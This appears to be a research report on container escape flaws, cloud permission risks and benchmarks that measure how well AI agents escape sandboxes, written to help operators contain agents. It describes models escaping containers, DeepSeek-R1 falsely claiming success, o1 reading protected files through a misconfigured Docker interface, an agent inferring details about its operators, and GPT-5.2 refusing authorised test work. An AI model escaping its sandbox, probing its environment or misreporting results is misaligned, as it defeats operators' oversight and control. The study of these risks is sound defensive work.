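Many of the runtime flaws have a common cause. In *Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes*, Reeves, Tian and colleagues collected all 59 CVEs published for 11 container runtimes between January 2016 and March 2021, and found public exploits for 28. Thirteen of those 28 CVEs led to escapes, and nine exploits covered all 13. In each of the nine exploits, a host resource, such as a file or the runtime's own program, had become accessible inside the container. The Leaky Vessels flaw in runc, which appeared three years after the study's data ended, fits the same description.

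Timing is another recurring problem. A privileged program checks a file that the attacker controls, and the attacker replaces the file before the program uses it. The 2025 runc flaws, one of the BuildKit flaws and the first NVIDIA flaw all involved this kind of race. Sarai calls the runc errors "very easy-to-make logic flaws" and reports that two other runtimes, crun and youki, had similar ones. Different teams wrote the three runtimes, but because all three had similar errors, an operator who switched from one to another would probably have gained little.

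Fixes also tend to address the reported attack more fully than the underlying mistake. A 2019 flaw let an attacker redirect one of runc's security settings to a fake file, so the maintainers made runc check that the file was of the right type. One of the 2025 flaws let an attacker bypass that check by using a different file of the right type. The maintainers already knew such an attack was possible and had discussed it at conferences, but they received the report before they had finished a broader fix. They then reviewed every place where runc writes to a file and found no more problematic cases. NVIDIA's incomplete fix of 2024 is a second example of a fix that left the underlying mistake partly unaddressed.

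Several flaws arose where two components meet. In the CRI-O case, Kubernetes and the helper program each interpreted the text in a reasonable way, but their interpretations differed. In CVE-2020-8558, programs using internal addresses relied on a network rule that Kubernetes had changed. Such flaws are good evidence that complexity itself causes leaks, because a review of either component alone could easily miss them. The components' documented responsibilities also leave some gaps. The threat model of containerd, the program that manages images and calls runc, guarantees that a container will gain no privileges beyond those Kubernetes requested, but it does not guarantee protection against containerd's own plugins. These run as part of containerd's trusted computing base, so each added plugin increases the amount of code that must be correct.

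### Which flaws can an agent reach?

A coding agent usually runs inside a container that its operator has already chosen, configured and started, so there are many runtime flaws it cannot exploit. All three runc flaws of 2025 require the attacker to start a container with custom mount settings. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, says the risk is much lower for organisations that use a controlled set of images, and highest where users can bring their own images.

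An agent may need to build and start containers to test a program, as software developers routinely do. Sarai notes that a build file is enough to trigger the 2025 flaws. If the agent sends its builds to a container engine on the host, a flaw in the runtime exposes the host. If the agent has its own engine inside a microVM, as in Docker's product for agents, it remains inside the virtual machine even after escaping the container.

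Kernel flaws suit an agent better because they often require only an ordinary account and the ability to run code, and a shell provides both. But the container's configuration still matters. CVE-2022-0492 and CVE-2026-53362 were exploitable only under certain settings, while CVE-2026-80521 was reachable from a standard container.

One of those settings, the user namespace, can block some attacks and make others possible. It gives a container its own set of user IDs, so that root inside the container is an ordinary user on the host. Reeves and colleagues found that this stopped seven of the nine runtime exploits, and Sarai recommends it against two of the 2025 flaws. But Red Hat explains that CVE-2026-53362 was exploitable on its default system because ordinary users could create user namespaces. A process becomes root within any user namespace it creates, so it can use networking features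 that the kernel otherwise reserves for administrators, which exposes more of the kernel's code to attack. A container specialist in iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* concludes that user namespaces may make kernel vulnerabilities worse.

The two findings are compatible. An operator can get the benefit by placing the container in a user namespace, and use a system-call filter to avoid the danger of programs inside it creating more of them. Red Hat's cruder emergency workaround turned off user namespaces for the whole machine. Red Hat warned that this would break containers that run without root privileges, which are themselves a security measure.

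### How many container vulnerabilities are there?

Jarkas, Ko and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 200 container-related vulnerabilities in *A Container Security Survey*. They sorted them into 47 categories across 11 attack vectors, or ways in, according to *A Systematic Mapping Study on Risks and Vulnerabilities in Software Containers* (Sroor, Das and colleagues, 2025). Container escape and image tampering are both among the most frequent types. The survey concentrates on clouds in which many customers share machines, a setup more like a service that runs agents for many companies than one developer's laptop.

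Other counts cover more than container escapes. *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (2021) describes a collection of 223 container-related exploits that includes attacks on web applications, servers and libraries. Many of these would compromise a program inside a container without threatening the container's boundary. Sroor and colleagues cite research that found many vulnerabilities in container images, mostly in outdated packages. An agent that can already run any command gains little from a vulnerable library inside its own container, so these totals are almost no help in judging how well the sandbox contains it.

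NanoVMs, which sells an alternative to containers and so has an interest in making them look bad, counted only escapes and found 16 from the start of 2025 to early February 2026. Eight were in runtimes and the others were in software such as orchestrators. The count is still rather low, because it includes no kernel flaws. Adding privilege escalations in the kernel would raise it, but would also require deciding which of them work from inside a container.

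The Linux kernel's own CVE total is even harder to interpret. Outside organisations assigned the kernel's CVE numbers until February 2024, when the kernel project took over. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* explains that the team is "overly cautious" because almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and that many entries are irrelevant to any particular system.

Jones (2024), a member of the kernel's CVE team, describes its early work in *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned*. The team's three members read every change to the stable versions of the kernel and voted on whether it fixed a possible security problem. A change with three votes received a CVE number, and one with two votes got a second review. Of 16,514 changes, 863 (about 5%) received CVE numbers. The team had withdrawn 65 after objections. Jones says the phrase "any bugfix" in the documentation is misleading, because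 the team would never assign a number to, for example, a fix for a broken indicator light.

The kernel's CVE team does not rate severity. Jones argues that it cannot, because a flaw that is unreachable on one machine may be trivial to exploit on another, and a minor flaw can be one step in a longer attack. The policy is reasonable for the kernel's developers, but it makes the total number of kernel CVEs almost useless as a measure of escape risk. A jump in that number after February 2024 reflects the new rules at least in part, so it is not good evidence that the code suddenly got worse.

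The rules also exclude any flaw in a version that the developers no longer support and, normally, any flaw that has not yet been fixed. An abandoned kernel can therefore have fewer recorded flaws than a current one.

Low counts can mislead here too, as they did for the smaller versions of OpenSSL. In Reeves and colleagues' data, Docker had 19 CVEs, runc had four and crun had one, but in 2025 crun turned out to have flaws similar to runc's. Likewise, some of the kernel flaws that researchers found in 2026 were many years old, so that year's cluster is a sign of more successful searching and does not necessarily mean that the code had become worse.

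Finally, the counts can't be used to estimate the chance of an escape, because no catalogue records how many containers were running hostile code, for how long, or with which versions and settings. CISA's catalogue is better evidence of real danger, and SecurityWeek reports that it has more than two dozen Linux kernel entries. However, it records only whether somebody exploited a flaw, not how often, and it omits attacks that nobody noticed or reported.

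### Does a stream of fixes mean the system is healthy?

A defender of containers could take the long list of flaws as a sign of good maintenance. Popular open-source software attracts many researchers, who report the flaws they find so that the maintainers can fix them. The runc case supports this view. Researchers from several companies found the flaws, and the maintainers sent the details privately to vendors three weeks before the public announcement, then released more than 20 patches with it. They also alerted competing projects.

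Jones makes a related argument about the kernel. Many companies used to install only the fixes that had CVE numbers, so they missed hundreds of other security fixes. More CVEs could therefore make machines safer if operators respond by installing every update.

This defence works for the maintainers but only partly for the people who run the software. Publishing a fix tells attackers where the flaw is, and each machine stays vulnerable until its operator installs the fix. Updates can disrupt service, which encourages operators to delay them. In Sarai's own stress tests, an early version of the runc patches made containers fail to start in up to about 3% of attempts, and the maintainers had to add another patch to fix this. A kernel update usually requires a restart, which interrupts every container on the machine.

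A good repair process is also weak evidence about the flaws that remain. Dirty COW stayed in the kernel through nine years of maintenance, and SCTPhantom through 18. If researchers keep finding flaws that old, others of the same age probably remain, though the record can't show how many. For an operator, the time a machine spends with a known, unpatched flaw is a more useful measure than the number of CVEs. When the exploit for CVE-2026-80521 became public, Ubuntu's users had been waiting 47 days for a kernel fix that already existed. An agent that can search the internet for exploits could take advantage of any such delay.

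## Surveys of cloud permissions and credentials

An agent with the right credential can reach stored data without exploiting any of the flaws in the vulnerability record, because the cloud provider's permission rules, not the container, control access to that data. The evidence on this risk is mainly surveys of how organisations set permissions, most of them by companies that sell security products.

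### How a cloud decides who may do what

Cloud providers give identities to programs as well as people. A program may have a service account (an account meant for software) or temporarily take on a role (an identity with its own permissions).

The permissions are written in policies. In Amazon Web Services (AWS), each statement in a policy specifies who may or may not take which actions on which resources, such as files or databases. It can also set conditions, such as requiring that the request come from a certain network. AWS refuses every request by default. An allow statement can permit a request, but a deny statement overrides any allow. An asterisk stands for anything, so a single asterisk in an allow statement can give access to every file in an account.

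Providers also supply ready-made policies, which they can change without the customer doing anything. According to *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026), AWS accidentally changed the policy for its support service in December 2021 so that the service could read stored files. AWS had meant the service to see only descriptions of the files.

A program proves its identity with a credential. A long-lived key works until somebody revokes it. A program on a cloud virtual machine can instead request short-lived credentials for the machine's role from the instance metadata service, which has an internal address. Any code that can reach this address can request them, including code run by an agent, so operators often need to block access to it.

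Kubernetes has a separate permission system, role-based access control. A pod normally uses a service account to contact the cluster's central server. A role lists permitted actions, and a binding connects the role to an account. *JANUS* (2026) explains that the same list of permissions can apply to one section of the cluster or to all of it, depending on the type of binding. To find out what a pod can do, an auditor therefore has to read its account, every binding for that account and every role in those bindings.

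*KubeFence* (2025) points out that Kubernetes role-based access control checks the type of a request but not its contents. Permission to create pods therefore allows a user to create pods with weak isolation, unless another component inspects the request. An auditor reviewing permissions may miss this risk.

### Permissions that no single policy grants

*Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of access that depends on two policies together. A role called Ace belongs to one company's account, and a storage folder called Photo belongs to another's. Ace can read the folder only if policies on both sides allow it.

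If the folder's policy trusts Ace's whole account but Ace has no policy of its own, AWS refuses the request. It also refuses if Ace has a policy for reading Photo but the folder has none. If both policies exist, AWS allows the request, even though the folder's policy never mentions Ace. The folder's owner has in effect let the other account's administrator choose the readers, and cannot learn who they are from the folder's policy. Larger organisations add policies that cap what whole groups of accounts can do.

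Barnett and colleagues, who work at AWS, also tested whether its public documentation described these combinations correctly. They wrote a program that followed the documentation and a separate logical model of the real system, then compared both with the real system on about 1,500 test cases. The model matched the real system in every case. The documentation missed two edge cases, and AWS corrected it. A customer who followed the documentation exactly could therefore have misjudged who had access, which is good evidence that complexity itself causes errors here. However, the tests covered possible combinations rather than typical ones, so they do not show how often customers encounter such cases.

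### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers who used its compiler, a program that translates source code, could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system folder so that it could record usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records with debugging output. The customer had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

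Hardy could not trace the problem to a faulty line of code. The compiler was correct when its programmers wrote it and became unsafe when Tymshare gave it the extra permission. Attempts to fix such problems with more rules made the system harder to understand. New permissions opened security holes in programs that had been secure, and new restrictions broke legitimate programs. Eventually, the rule for opening a file needed fourteen logical "and"s and "or"s.

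Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, references that identify a file and carry permission to use it. These differ from Linux capabilities, which divide up root's powers. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing records unless the customer already had that capability.

An agent is in a similar position to Hardy's compiler, because it has its operator's permissions and reads text from strangers. Suppose the store's agent can write to a folder that holds both test results and the price list, and a customer uses a bug report to ask the agent to save its findings under the price list's name. If the agent complies, the cloud provider receives a valid request from an authorised account. The compiler received its customer's file name separately from its own instructions, but Pirch and colleagues found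 that all four OpenClaw-style agents they examined mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's input, which makes it harder for an agent to tell whose request it is carrying out.

### The Capital One breach

In 2019 an intruder used one cloud role to copy data about roughly 100 million people who had applied for credit cards from the US bank Capital One. Martini's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), an FBI agent's statement to a federal court, describes the intrusion. A misconfigured firewall let outside commands reach one of the bank's cloud servers, which executed them. This gave the intruder credentials for a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role". The intruder used them to list more than 700 storage folders and copy data from those the role could read. The data included about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers.

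The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) alleges that the intruder looked for the same kind of firewall error at other customers of the cloud company and stole data from more than 30 organisations in all. The stolen credentials belonged to accounts that already had permission to view and copy the data, and neither document describes an escape from a virtual machine or container.

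The bank's logs are evidence that the role was too broad, although neither document calls it that. According to Martini, the role did not normally list storage folders. It opened one of the stolen files only once between January 1 and July 20, 2019, on a day when the intruder was copying data. The bank could probably have withheld at least the permission to list folders without disrupting normal work. Martini's account doesn't support Yeboah-Duako and Datta's stronger claim that the breach was due to a wildcard that exposed all 700 folders. Martini mentions no wildcard and says that the intruder extracted data from only "certain of" the folders.

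The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), fined it $80 million. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) criticises the bank's risk assessment before its move to the cloud, its network controls, its data loss prevention and its handling of alerts. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings, which do not discuss the role.

The firewall error let the intruder in, and the role's permissions determined how much the intruder could take. An agent with such a role would already have the credentials from its operator, so it would not need the firewall error.

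### How common are excess permissions?

Yeboah-Duako and Datta, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, made the most detailed academic measurement. They studied 789 open-source applications written for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small functions on demand. Their software read each application's code, worked out which permissions it needed and compared them with those its developers had granted. They found excess permissions in 376 applications (48%). The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The paper gives inconsistent averages, so the medians and counts are safer to use.

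Much of the excess seems to come from convenience. In 699 of the applications, developers wrote a single policy for all the functions. One task-list application had five functions that each needed one database permission, but the shared policy gave every function six, so the function that displayed the tasks could also delete them.

Wildcards affected how many unneeded permissions an application had more than whether it had any. Among applications with a wildcard in their list of permitted actions, 59% had more permissions than they needed, compared with 44% of the others. Seven applications allowed every action on every resource in the account. For containing an agent, it is more worrying that 93 applications had permissions an intruder could use to gain further privileges, though only 19 needed them. Twelve could interfere with logs or alarms, though none needed to.

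These figures are estimates. The software can miss a call made through another developer's library and wrongly treat the permission that call needs as unnecessary. One function broke for this reason when Yeboah-Duako and Datta ran some of the applications with reduced permissions. The sample came from public GitHub projects with at least ten stars, which may include demonstrations that never held sensitive data. The study left out policies attached to resources, so it could not detect combinations like the one that gave Ace access to Photo.

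*KubeCap* (2026), another academic study, examined the Linux privileges of containers in 150 open-source Kubernetes projects. Only 38 projects (25%) configured these privileges, and 29 (19%) followed the strict practice of removing every privilege before restoring the necessary ones. Projects that don't configure them get the runtime's defaults, which often grant more privileges than necessary but don't by themselves allow a container escape.

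The best recent figures on long-lived keys come from Datadog, a company that sells cloud monitoring and security software. It analysed data from thousands of its customers, mostly in September 2026. The table gives results from its *State of Cloud Security* (2026).

| Measure | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with active keys whose key is over three years old | 30% | 29% | 13% |
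| Organisations whose GitHub software pipelines use only short-lived credentials | 54% | 22% | 5% |
| Organisations with long-lived keys for the provider's AI service, among its users | 17% | Nearly half | 97%, where such keys exist by default |

The share of old keys on AWS has risen from 20% in 2023, while the share on Azure has fallen from about 17% in 2024. The last row suggests that defaults matter a great deal, since almost every Azure organisation kept the keys the service had created for it. Datadog's customers already pay for monitoring, so they may not be typical.

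Datadog also found that 55% of organisations used a data perimeter on AWS, up from 40% a year earlier. A data perimeter rejects requests from untrusted accounts or networks, even if the credential is valid. It could stop a thief who copies a key and uses it elsewhere, as the Capital One intruder did, but it does much less to stop an agent, whose requests come from the trusted network.

Safer metadata services have a similar limitation. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reported that half of the AWS virtual machines in Datadog's data enforced a newer version of the service. That version requires a program to obtain a session token before asking for credentials, which makes it harder for an outsider to trick a web server into fetching them. An agent with a shell can usually obtain the token itself if it can reach the service.

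*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites surveys by CyberArk, an identity-security vendor, that found several dozen machine identities for every human one in a typical enterprise. That ratio makes it unrealistic to review every account manually, though it doesn't measure how many machine identities have excessive permissions.

Surveys like these can measure how common a condition is among the organisations or projects sampled, but they can't show whether an agent would use a permission it didn't need. That depends on the model, its task and the text it reads. None of these surveys separately examined the roles operators give to agents. The number of excess permissions also doesn't measure the danger, since one permission to delete backups may matter more than a hundred to read public settings.

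### What a solver can prove about a policy

Nobody can test every possible request, so AWS built Zelkova, a program that translates policies into logical formulas. Its basic task is to check whether one policy allows anything that another does not (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, 2018).

Their example is a university folder containing an exam. Policy X lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the folder, except that students cannot read the answers. Write X(p, a, r) for the claim that policy X allows person p to take action a on resource r, and Y(p, a, r) for the same claim about policy Y. An automated solver then checks whether

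X(p, a, r) ⇒ Y(p, a, r)

holds for every possible request. It does, so X is no more permissive than Y. The reverse is false, because Y would let anyone download, say, the class roster.

An administrator can use this comparison to set a limit. For example, Y could let people read files only when they are connected to the university's own network. A proof that the real policy allows nothing beyond Y covers every request, unlike a test with sample requests. Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if a policy contains something it cannot handle or the solver runs out of time.

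Zelkova examines one policy at a time, so it would miss Ace's access to Photo. Barnett and colleagues built their model to solve this problem by representing how policies combine, and Amazon uses it to find out who can reach its most sensitive data. AWS (2025) says a related tool for customers, IAM Access Analyzer, can list everyone in an organisation who has access to selected files or databases, taking identity, resource and organisation-wide policies into account.

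These tools can establish what a set of policies allows, but somebody has to decide what the policies should allow. AWS's *Review IAM Access Analyzer findings* leaves it to the customer to judge whether each case of access is intentional. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* notes that the tool has no information about who owns an outside account, and that in rare unclear cases it is designed to raise a false alarm rather than miss real access.

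Intent is even harder to specify for an agent, because the operator may not know which files a task will require until the agent starts work. A solver could prove that the store's agent can read only the files in one folder, but not that the agent needs all of them. There is also less published work on clouds other than AWS. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) observes that researchers have covered AWS well but paid little attention to Azure.

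### Credentials designed for agents

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues against giving an agent an ordinary service account, though many organisations would find this easiest. Its reason is that developers often put such an account's long-lived credentials in configuration files and nobody reviews its permissions. Sharing a credential increases the risk, as with Hugging Face's shared cluster credential in the 2026 incident.

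The proposed alternative combines an identity that expires within minutes with a token for the task. The token would name the person the agent is acting for, the tools and network destinations it may use, a budget and an expiry time. If the agent handed work to a second agent, it could pass on only permissions it already had. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also proposes recording which copy of the agent is running and which tools it has. An application's name is not enough, because the agent itself decides which operations seem relevant.

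In the online store, a token might last fifteen minutes and permit uploads to one folder. The agent could not use it to read customer records, and a stolen copy would soon expire. But the agent, or malicious code running alongside it, could still misuse the folder during those fifteen minutes. Datadog reports that Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spreads through software packages, collects long-lived keys as well as short-lived credentials from the instance metadata service. An agent that installs packages could run such malware without detecting it.

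Existing standards for delegation were not built to limit a sequence of actions. When OAuth, which many websites use to let one program act for a user, issues a token, it checks whether the program may have access. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that extensions to OAuth can record a chain of programs acting for one another, but do not automatically narrow the permissions at each step. They also do not restrict combinations of actions. For example, an agent may need to read a customer list and send email, but a token that allows both would let it email the list to a stranger.

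Other designs, like the proxy in *Tracekit Box*, keep the credential away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a custodian that holds the credentials, checks the agent's permissions and carries out the operation itself. The custodian could refuse requests that the credentials alone would allow.

AWS sells a gateway that makes a similar check. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) explains that the gateway compares each of an agent's tool requests with policies outside the agent's code. Once an operator attaches a set of policies, the gateway blocks any request they do not permit. The policies are written in Cedar, a language designed for automated analysis. AWS argues that the approach can work at scale only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour, which seems right.

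Developers can also describe a rule in plain English. AWS then generates a Cedar policy and checks it with automated reasoning. This is convenient, but the translation is another step where the policy can differ from what the developer meant.

A gateway can check only the requests that pass through it. If the agent also has a shell, an open network connection and a separate key, it can contact a service directly, so the operator has to remove those other routes. The operator also has to protect any custodian especially well, because the custodian may hold the credentials of every agent it serves.

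## A benchmark of container escape by AI models

SandboxEscapeBench tests whether an AI agent can find and use a weakness in its container, which a list of CVEs or a survey of permissions cannot show. It places a model in a container with a known weakness and asks it to get out. Marchand and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, published the benchmark in March 2026. They later revised their paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning because newer models had already surpassed the first results.

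### A container inside a virtual machine

The researchers ran each container inside a virtual machine so that models could escape without gaining access to anything real. They put a short text file, the flag, on the virtual machine's disk. A model that reads the flag has escaped from the container, but the virtual machine still separates it from the computer that runs the test.

The scoring software accepts only the flag's exact text. This strictness was useful because DeepSeek-R1 submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per run and falsely claimed success in 87% of the failed runs that the researchers checked.

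Each model has a shell, usually as root inside the container, and an internet connection but no search tool. Its instructions say that it is in a container and must read a file on the host, but they don't name the weakness to exploit. They also describe the model as a researcher helping an ethical security company and permit it to do "anything necessary to complete the challenge". Nobody monitors the run, so the model doesn't need to be stealthy.

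Of the 18 tasks, four concern the orchestrator, eight the container runtime and its settings, and six the kernel. Of the same 18, eight involve misconfigurations, such as a container with all of root's capabilities, and ten use flaws from the CVE catalogue, including Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe and two in runc. Marchand and colleagues wrote a working solution for each task to confirm that it was solvable.

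A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need, from under ten minutes at level 1 to an hour or two at level 5. Two other experts also rated the tasks. One matched the first expert's ratings on only 11 tasks and the other on only 10, though neither differed by more than two levels. The levels are a rough guide to difficulty for people and turned out to be a poorer one for models.

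### What the first models could do

Nine models made five attempts at each task. Each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both escaped every time at levels 1 and 2, 40% of the time at level 3 and never at levels 4 and 5. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeding in 18% of its attempts and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, in 16%.

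The paper's detailed results differ slightly from these figures, with 49% for GPT-5 and 52% for Opus 4.5. Most of the difference for Opus 4.5 comes from two successes on one level 5 task. The main text leaves these out, possibly because the model had found an unintended solution to that task during development.

Five attempts are also too few to show that a model can't do a task. When a model fails all five, the paper's 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0 to 43%. A model that solves a task one time in four would fail all five attempts fairly often.

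OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of its runs. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but its score probably also reflects reluctance, even though the instructions gave permission. GPT-5.2 gave up before using all its tokens in 92% of its failures. Messages resembling refusals appeared in the transcripts of about 46% of its runs, and in many of them it asked for proof of authorisation.

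Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. This trend was an average over very different tasks. On a single task, a model might fail at every budget up to some threshold and then succeed, so failure at a small budget is weak evidence that a container is safe.

Many runs cost only about $1 each, so an attacker could afford enough of them to make an escape likely even if the chance in each run is small.

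The researchers also tried telling GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 what the weakness was. The hint helped both models greatly when they had fewer than about 100,000 tokens. With more tokens, it roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. Much of Opus 4.5's difficulty was therefore in finding the weakness. An agent with a search engine could look up known flaws in its kernel version, so the benchmark may understate what such an agent could do.

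### The ceiling disappears

AISI announced the benchmark on March 23, 2026, in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, which reported that no model had solved the hardest tasks. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. When Marchand and colleagues tested the model, it solved all 18 tasks at least once and succeeded in 84% of its runs.

They compare this with Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which they say succeeded on "56% of samples". Their detailed results show that 56% is the share of tasks Opus 4.5 solved at least once (ten of 18). It succeeded in 52% of its individual runs. The improvement was therefore from 56% to 100% of tasks, or from 52% to 84% of runs.

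The table separates misconfigurations from CVE flaws, using the average of the published success rates for the tasks in each group.

| Model | Tokens per run | Misconfigurations (8 tasks) | CVE flaws (10 tasks) | All runs | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 98% | 10% | 49% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 12% | 52% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 90% | 44% | 64% | 15 |
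| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 38% | 66% | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 44% | 68% | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 98% | 74% | 84% | 18 |

The best of the first models could already escape from nearly every misconfigured container, and almost all the later improvement was on CVE flaws. Difficulty explains part of the gap in success rates, since the misconfigurations are at levels 1 to 3 and the flaws at levels 3 to 5. But the gap is also large within level 3, where Opus 4.5 succeeded every time on the two misconfigurations and only 16% of the time on the five flaws. An agent can exploit a misconfiguration using the software's ordinary functions, whereas a flaw usually requires it to write or adapt attack code and get the details right.

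The first results suggested that a team could avoid the obvious setup errors, fall somewhat behind on patches and still be fairly safe from its own agents, because the models could not exploit the harder flaws. The update shows that models can now exploit every flaw in the benchmark, so teams can no longer rely on that protection for any of them. The benchmark also has little room left to measure further progress.

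The models' rate of improvement is harder to judge because the newer ones had 40 times as many tokens per run, and some of the gain must come from that larger budget. Separating the effect of the budget from that of better models matters for forecasts but is little help to an operator, since an attacker can buy the larger budget too.

In all 14 of its failures, Mythos Preview crashed its sandbox while trying to escape and could no longer run commands. Crashes accounted for 47% to 65% of the failures of the other three newer models in the table. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. This is a sensible way to score escapes, but it means that none of Mythos Preview's failures is evidence that the model couldn't work out a task.

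A crash can itself also do harm. In 18 of the newer models' 75 crashes, the whole virtual machine stopped responding. On a company's server, that would interrupt every other container.

Half of Mythos Preview's failures were on the two level 4 tasks, both of which involve Kubernetes. It succeeded in 30% of its runs on these tasks, compared with 87% at level 5, and no other model in the published results solved either level 4 task. An expert's estimate of how long a person would need to exploit a weakness is therefore an unreliable guide to whether an agent can exploit it.

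### Holes that nobody planted

While building the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found that models had solved some tasks without using the intended weakness. Of the four unintended routes they describe, two relied on default login settings in the virtual-machine layer, and two used other known flaws in old kernels that the team had installed for particular tasks. None of them led out of the virtual machine. The team corrected the settings and removed kernel features and privileges that the tasks did not need.

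The old kernels are the less surprising case, because a 2016 kernel with one known flaw will contain others from the same period. An operator who is years behind on updates has the same problem, and fixing only the flaw in the news won't solve it.

The login settings are more relevant to sandboxes in general. The researchers were specialists building a test of isolation, and they still left well-known defaults in place. Their attention was on the container, but the error was in supporting software. Such errors are typical of systems with many parts, because each part has its own defaults and somebody has to know about all of them. AISI similarly concludes that gaps appear easily in container setups "even when designed by security-conscious teams".

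The team found these routes by examining the transcripts of successful escapes. An operator who checked only whether the agent had finished its work could easily have missed them. Four cases from one project aren't enough to estimate a rate, but they are the benchmark's only evidence about weaknesses that its designers did not intend.

In a separate AISI exercise, an agent worked out an employee's full name, the institute's cloud provider and an accurate chronology of its research themes without escaping its sandbox. AISI tried to harden the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information. The sandbox contained many small traces of the systems around it, such as configuration files and version numbers, so others remained when one was removed.

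### From a score to a risk

For an agent to escape in ordinary use, its sandbox must have a weakness, the agent must try to exploit it, and the attempt must succeed. The chance of an escape in one run is roughly

P(escape) = P(weakness) × P(attempt, given a weakness) × P(success, given both).

SandboxEscapeBench measures only the last of these. It plants a weakness in every container and tells every model to escape, which in effect sets the first two probabilities to 1.

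Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one sandbox in 50 has a suitable weakness, and that an agent in such a sandbox tries to escape in one run out of 10,000. With Opus 4.5's success rate of 52%, an escape would occur about once in a million runs, and with Mythos Preview's 84%, about once in 600,000. Switching from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview raises the risk by about 60%, but either of the two invented numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

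The calculation also treats the chance of a weakness as a fixed property of the sandbox, but that chance depends partly on the agent, because an unknown flaw is harmless until someone finds it. Every successful escape in the first round of results used a flaw that was already public. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes a later test, with no planted weakness, in which a model found previously unknown flaws in virtual-machine software. Even a fully updated sandbox may have a flaw that such a model can exploit.

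There is little evidence on how often the planted weaknesses occur in real agent sandboxes. AISI says that similar misconfigurations can easily arise in developers' tools, improvised test systems and fast-moving prototypes. This is plausible, and the unintended routes support it, but it rests on the judgement of experienced people rather than a count.

The benchmark shows even less about whether a model would try to escape without being told to. A model that follows an instruction to escape might never try it while fixing a checkout page. GPT-5.2's refusals were responses to a request that looked like hacking, so they don't show what it would do if a sandbox merely got in the way of an ordinary task. Marchand and colleagues cite one real case, from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model in 2024. During a hacking exercise, the model found a misconfigured Docker control interface on the machine running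 the test and used it to read protected files. The exercise encouraged attacks of some kind, so the case shows that a model may take an unplanned route to its goal, but not how common this is in routine work.

Monitoring could stop some attempts, though perhaps not the easy ones. Most successful runs by the original nine models took fewer than 25 messages. If a person has to review each alarm, the agent might escape before anyone responds. Long attempts on difficult flaws, and the crashes they cause, should be easier to notice.

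Marchand and colleagues recommend that developers treat "plain Docker isolation" as insufficient by default. They cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use a hypervisor as a bare minimum, with containers inside it. The recommendation is sound, but the history of kernel and runtime flaws supports it more than the benchmark's scores do. None of the 18 tasks tests an up-to-date container with Docker's normal settings and no deliberate weakness.

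### Tests that include a sound container

Two other tests include containers without a planted weakness. The first is Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, a similarly named community project. Of its 15 challenges, eight require a model to escape from a container, three to send data past network restrictions and four to find planted credentials. To pass an escape challenge, the model must write a file on the host, which is a stricter requirement than reading one.

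Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 11 of the 15 challenges with hints about the techniques. It failed to escape from the default container, the one escape challenge with no intentional weakness. Gemini, GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini all passed the same five of the other seven escape challenges. This suggests that, with hints, the challenges are too easy or too dependent on their setup to distinguish between models. For instance, all three models failed one escape challenge because the container lacked files needed to build a kernel module, and Gemini failed a credential challenge because the service it was supposed to query did not exist.

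Gemini also passed all three data-transfer challenges, but these results are poor evidence about whether an agent can send data out through channels that a network filter permits. According to the documentation, the scorer checks the agent's output for the secret, which is in a file inside the container. An agent might therefore pass by printing the file, without sending anything.

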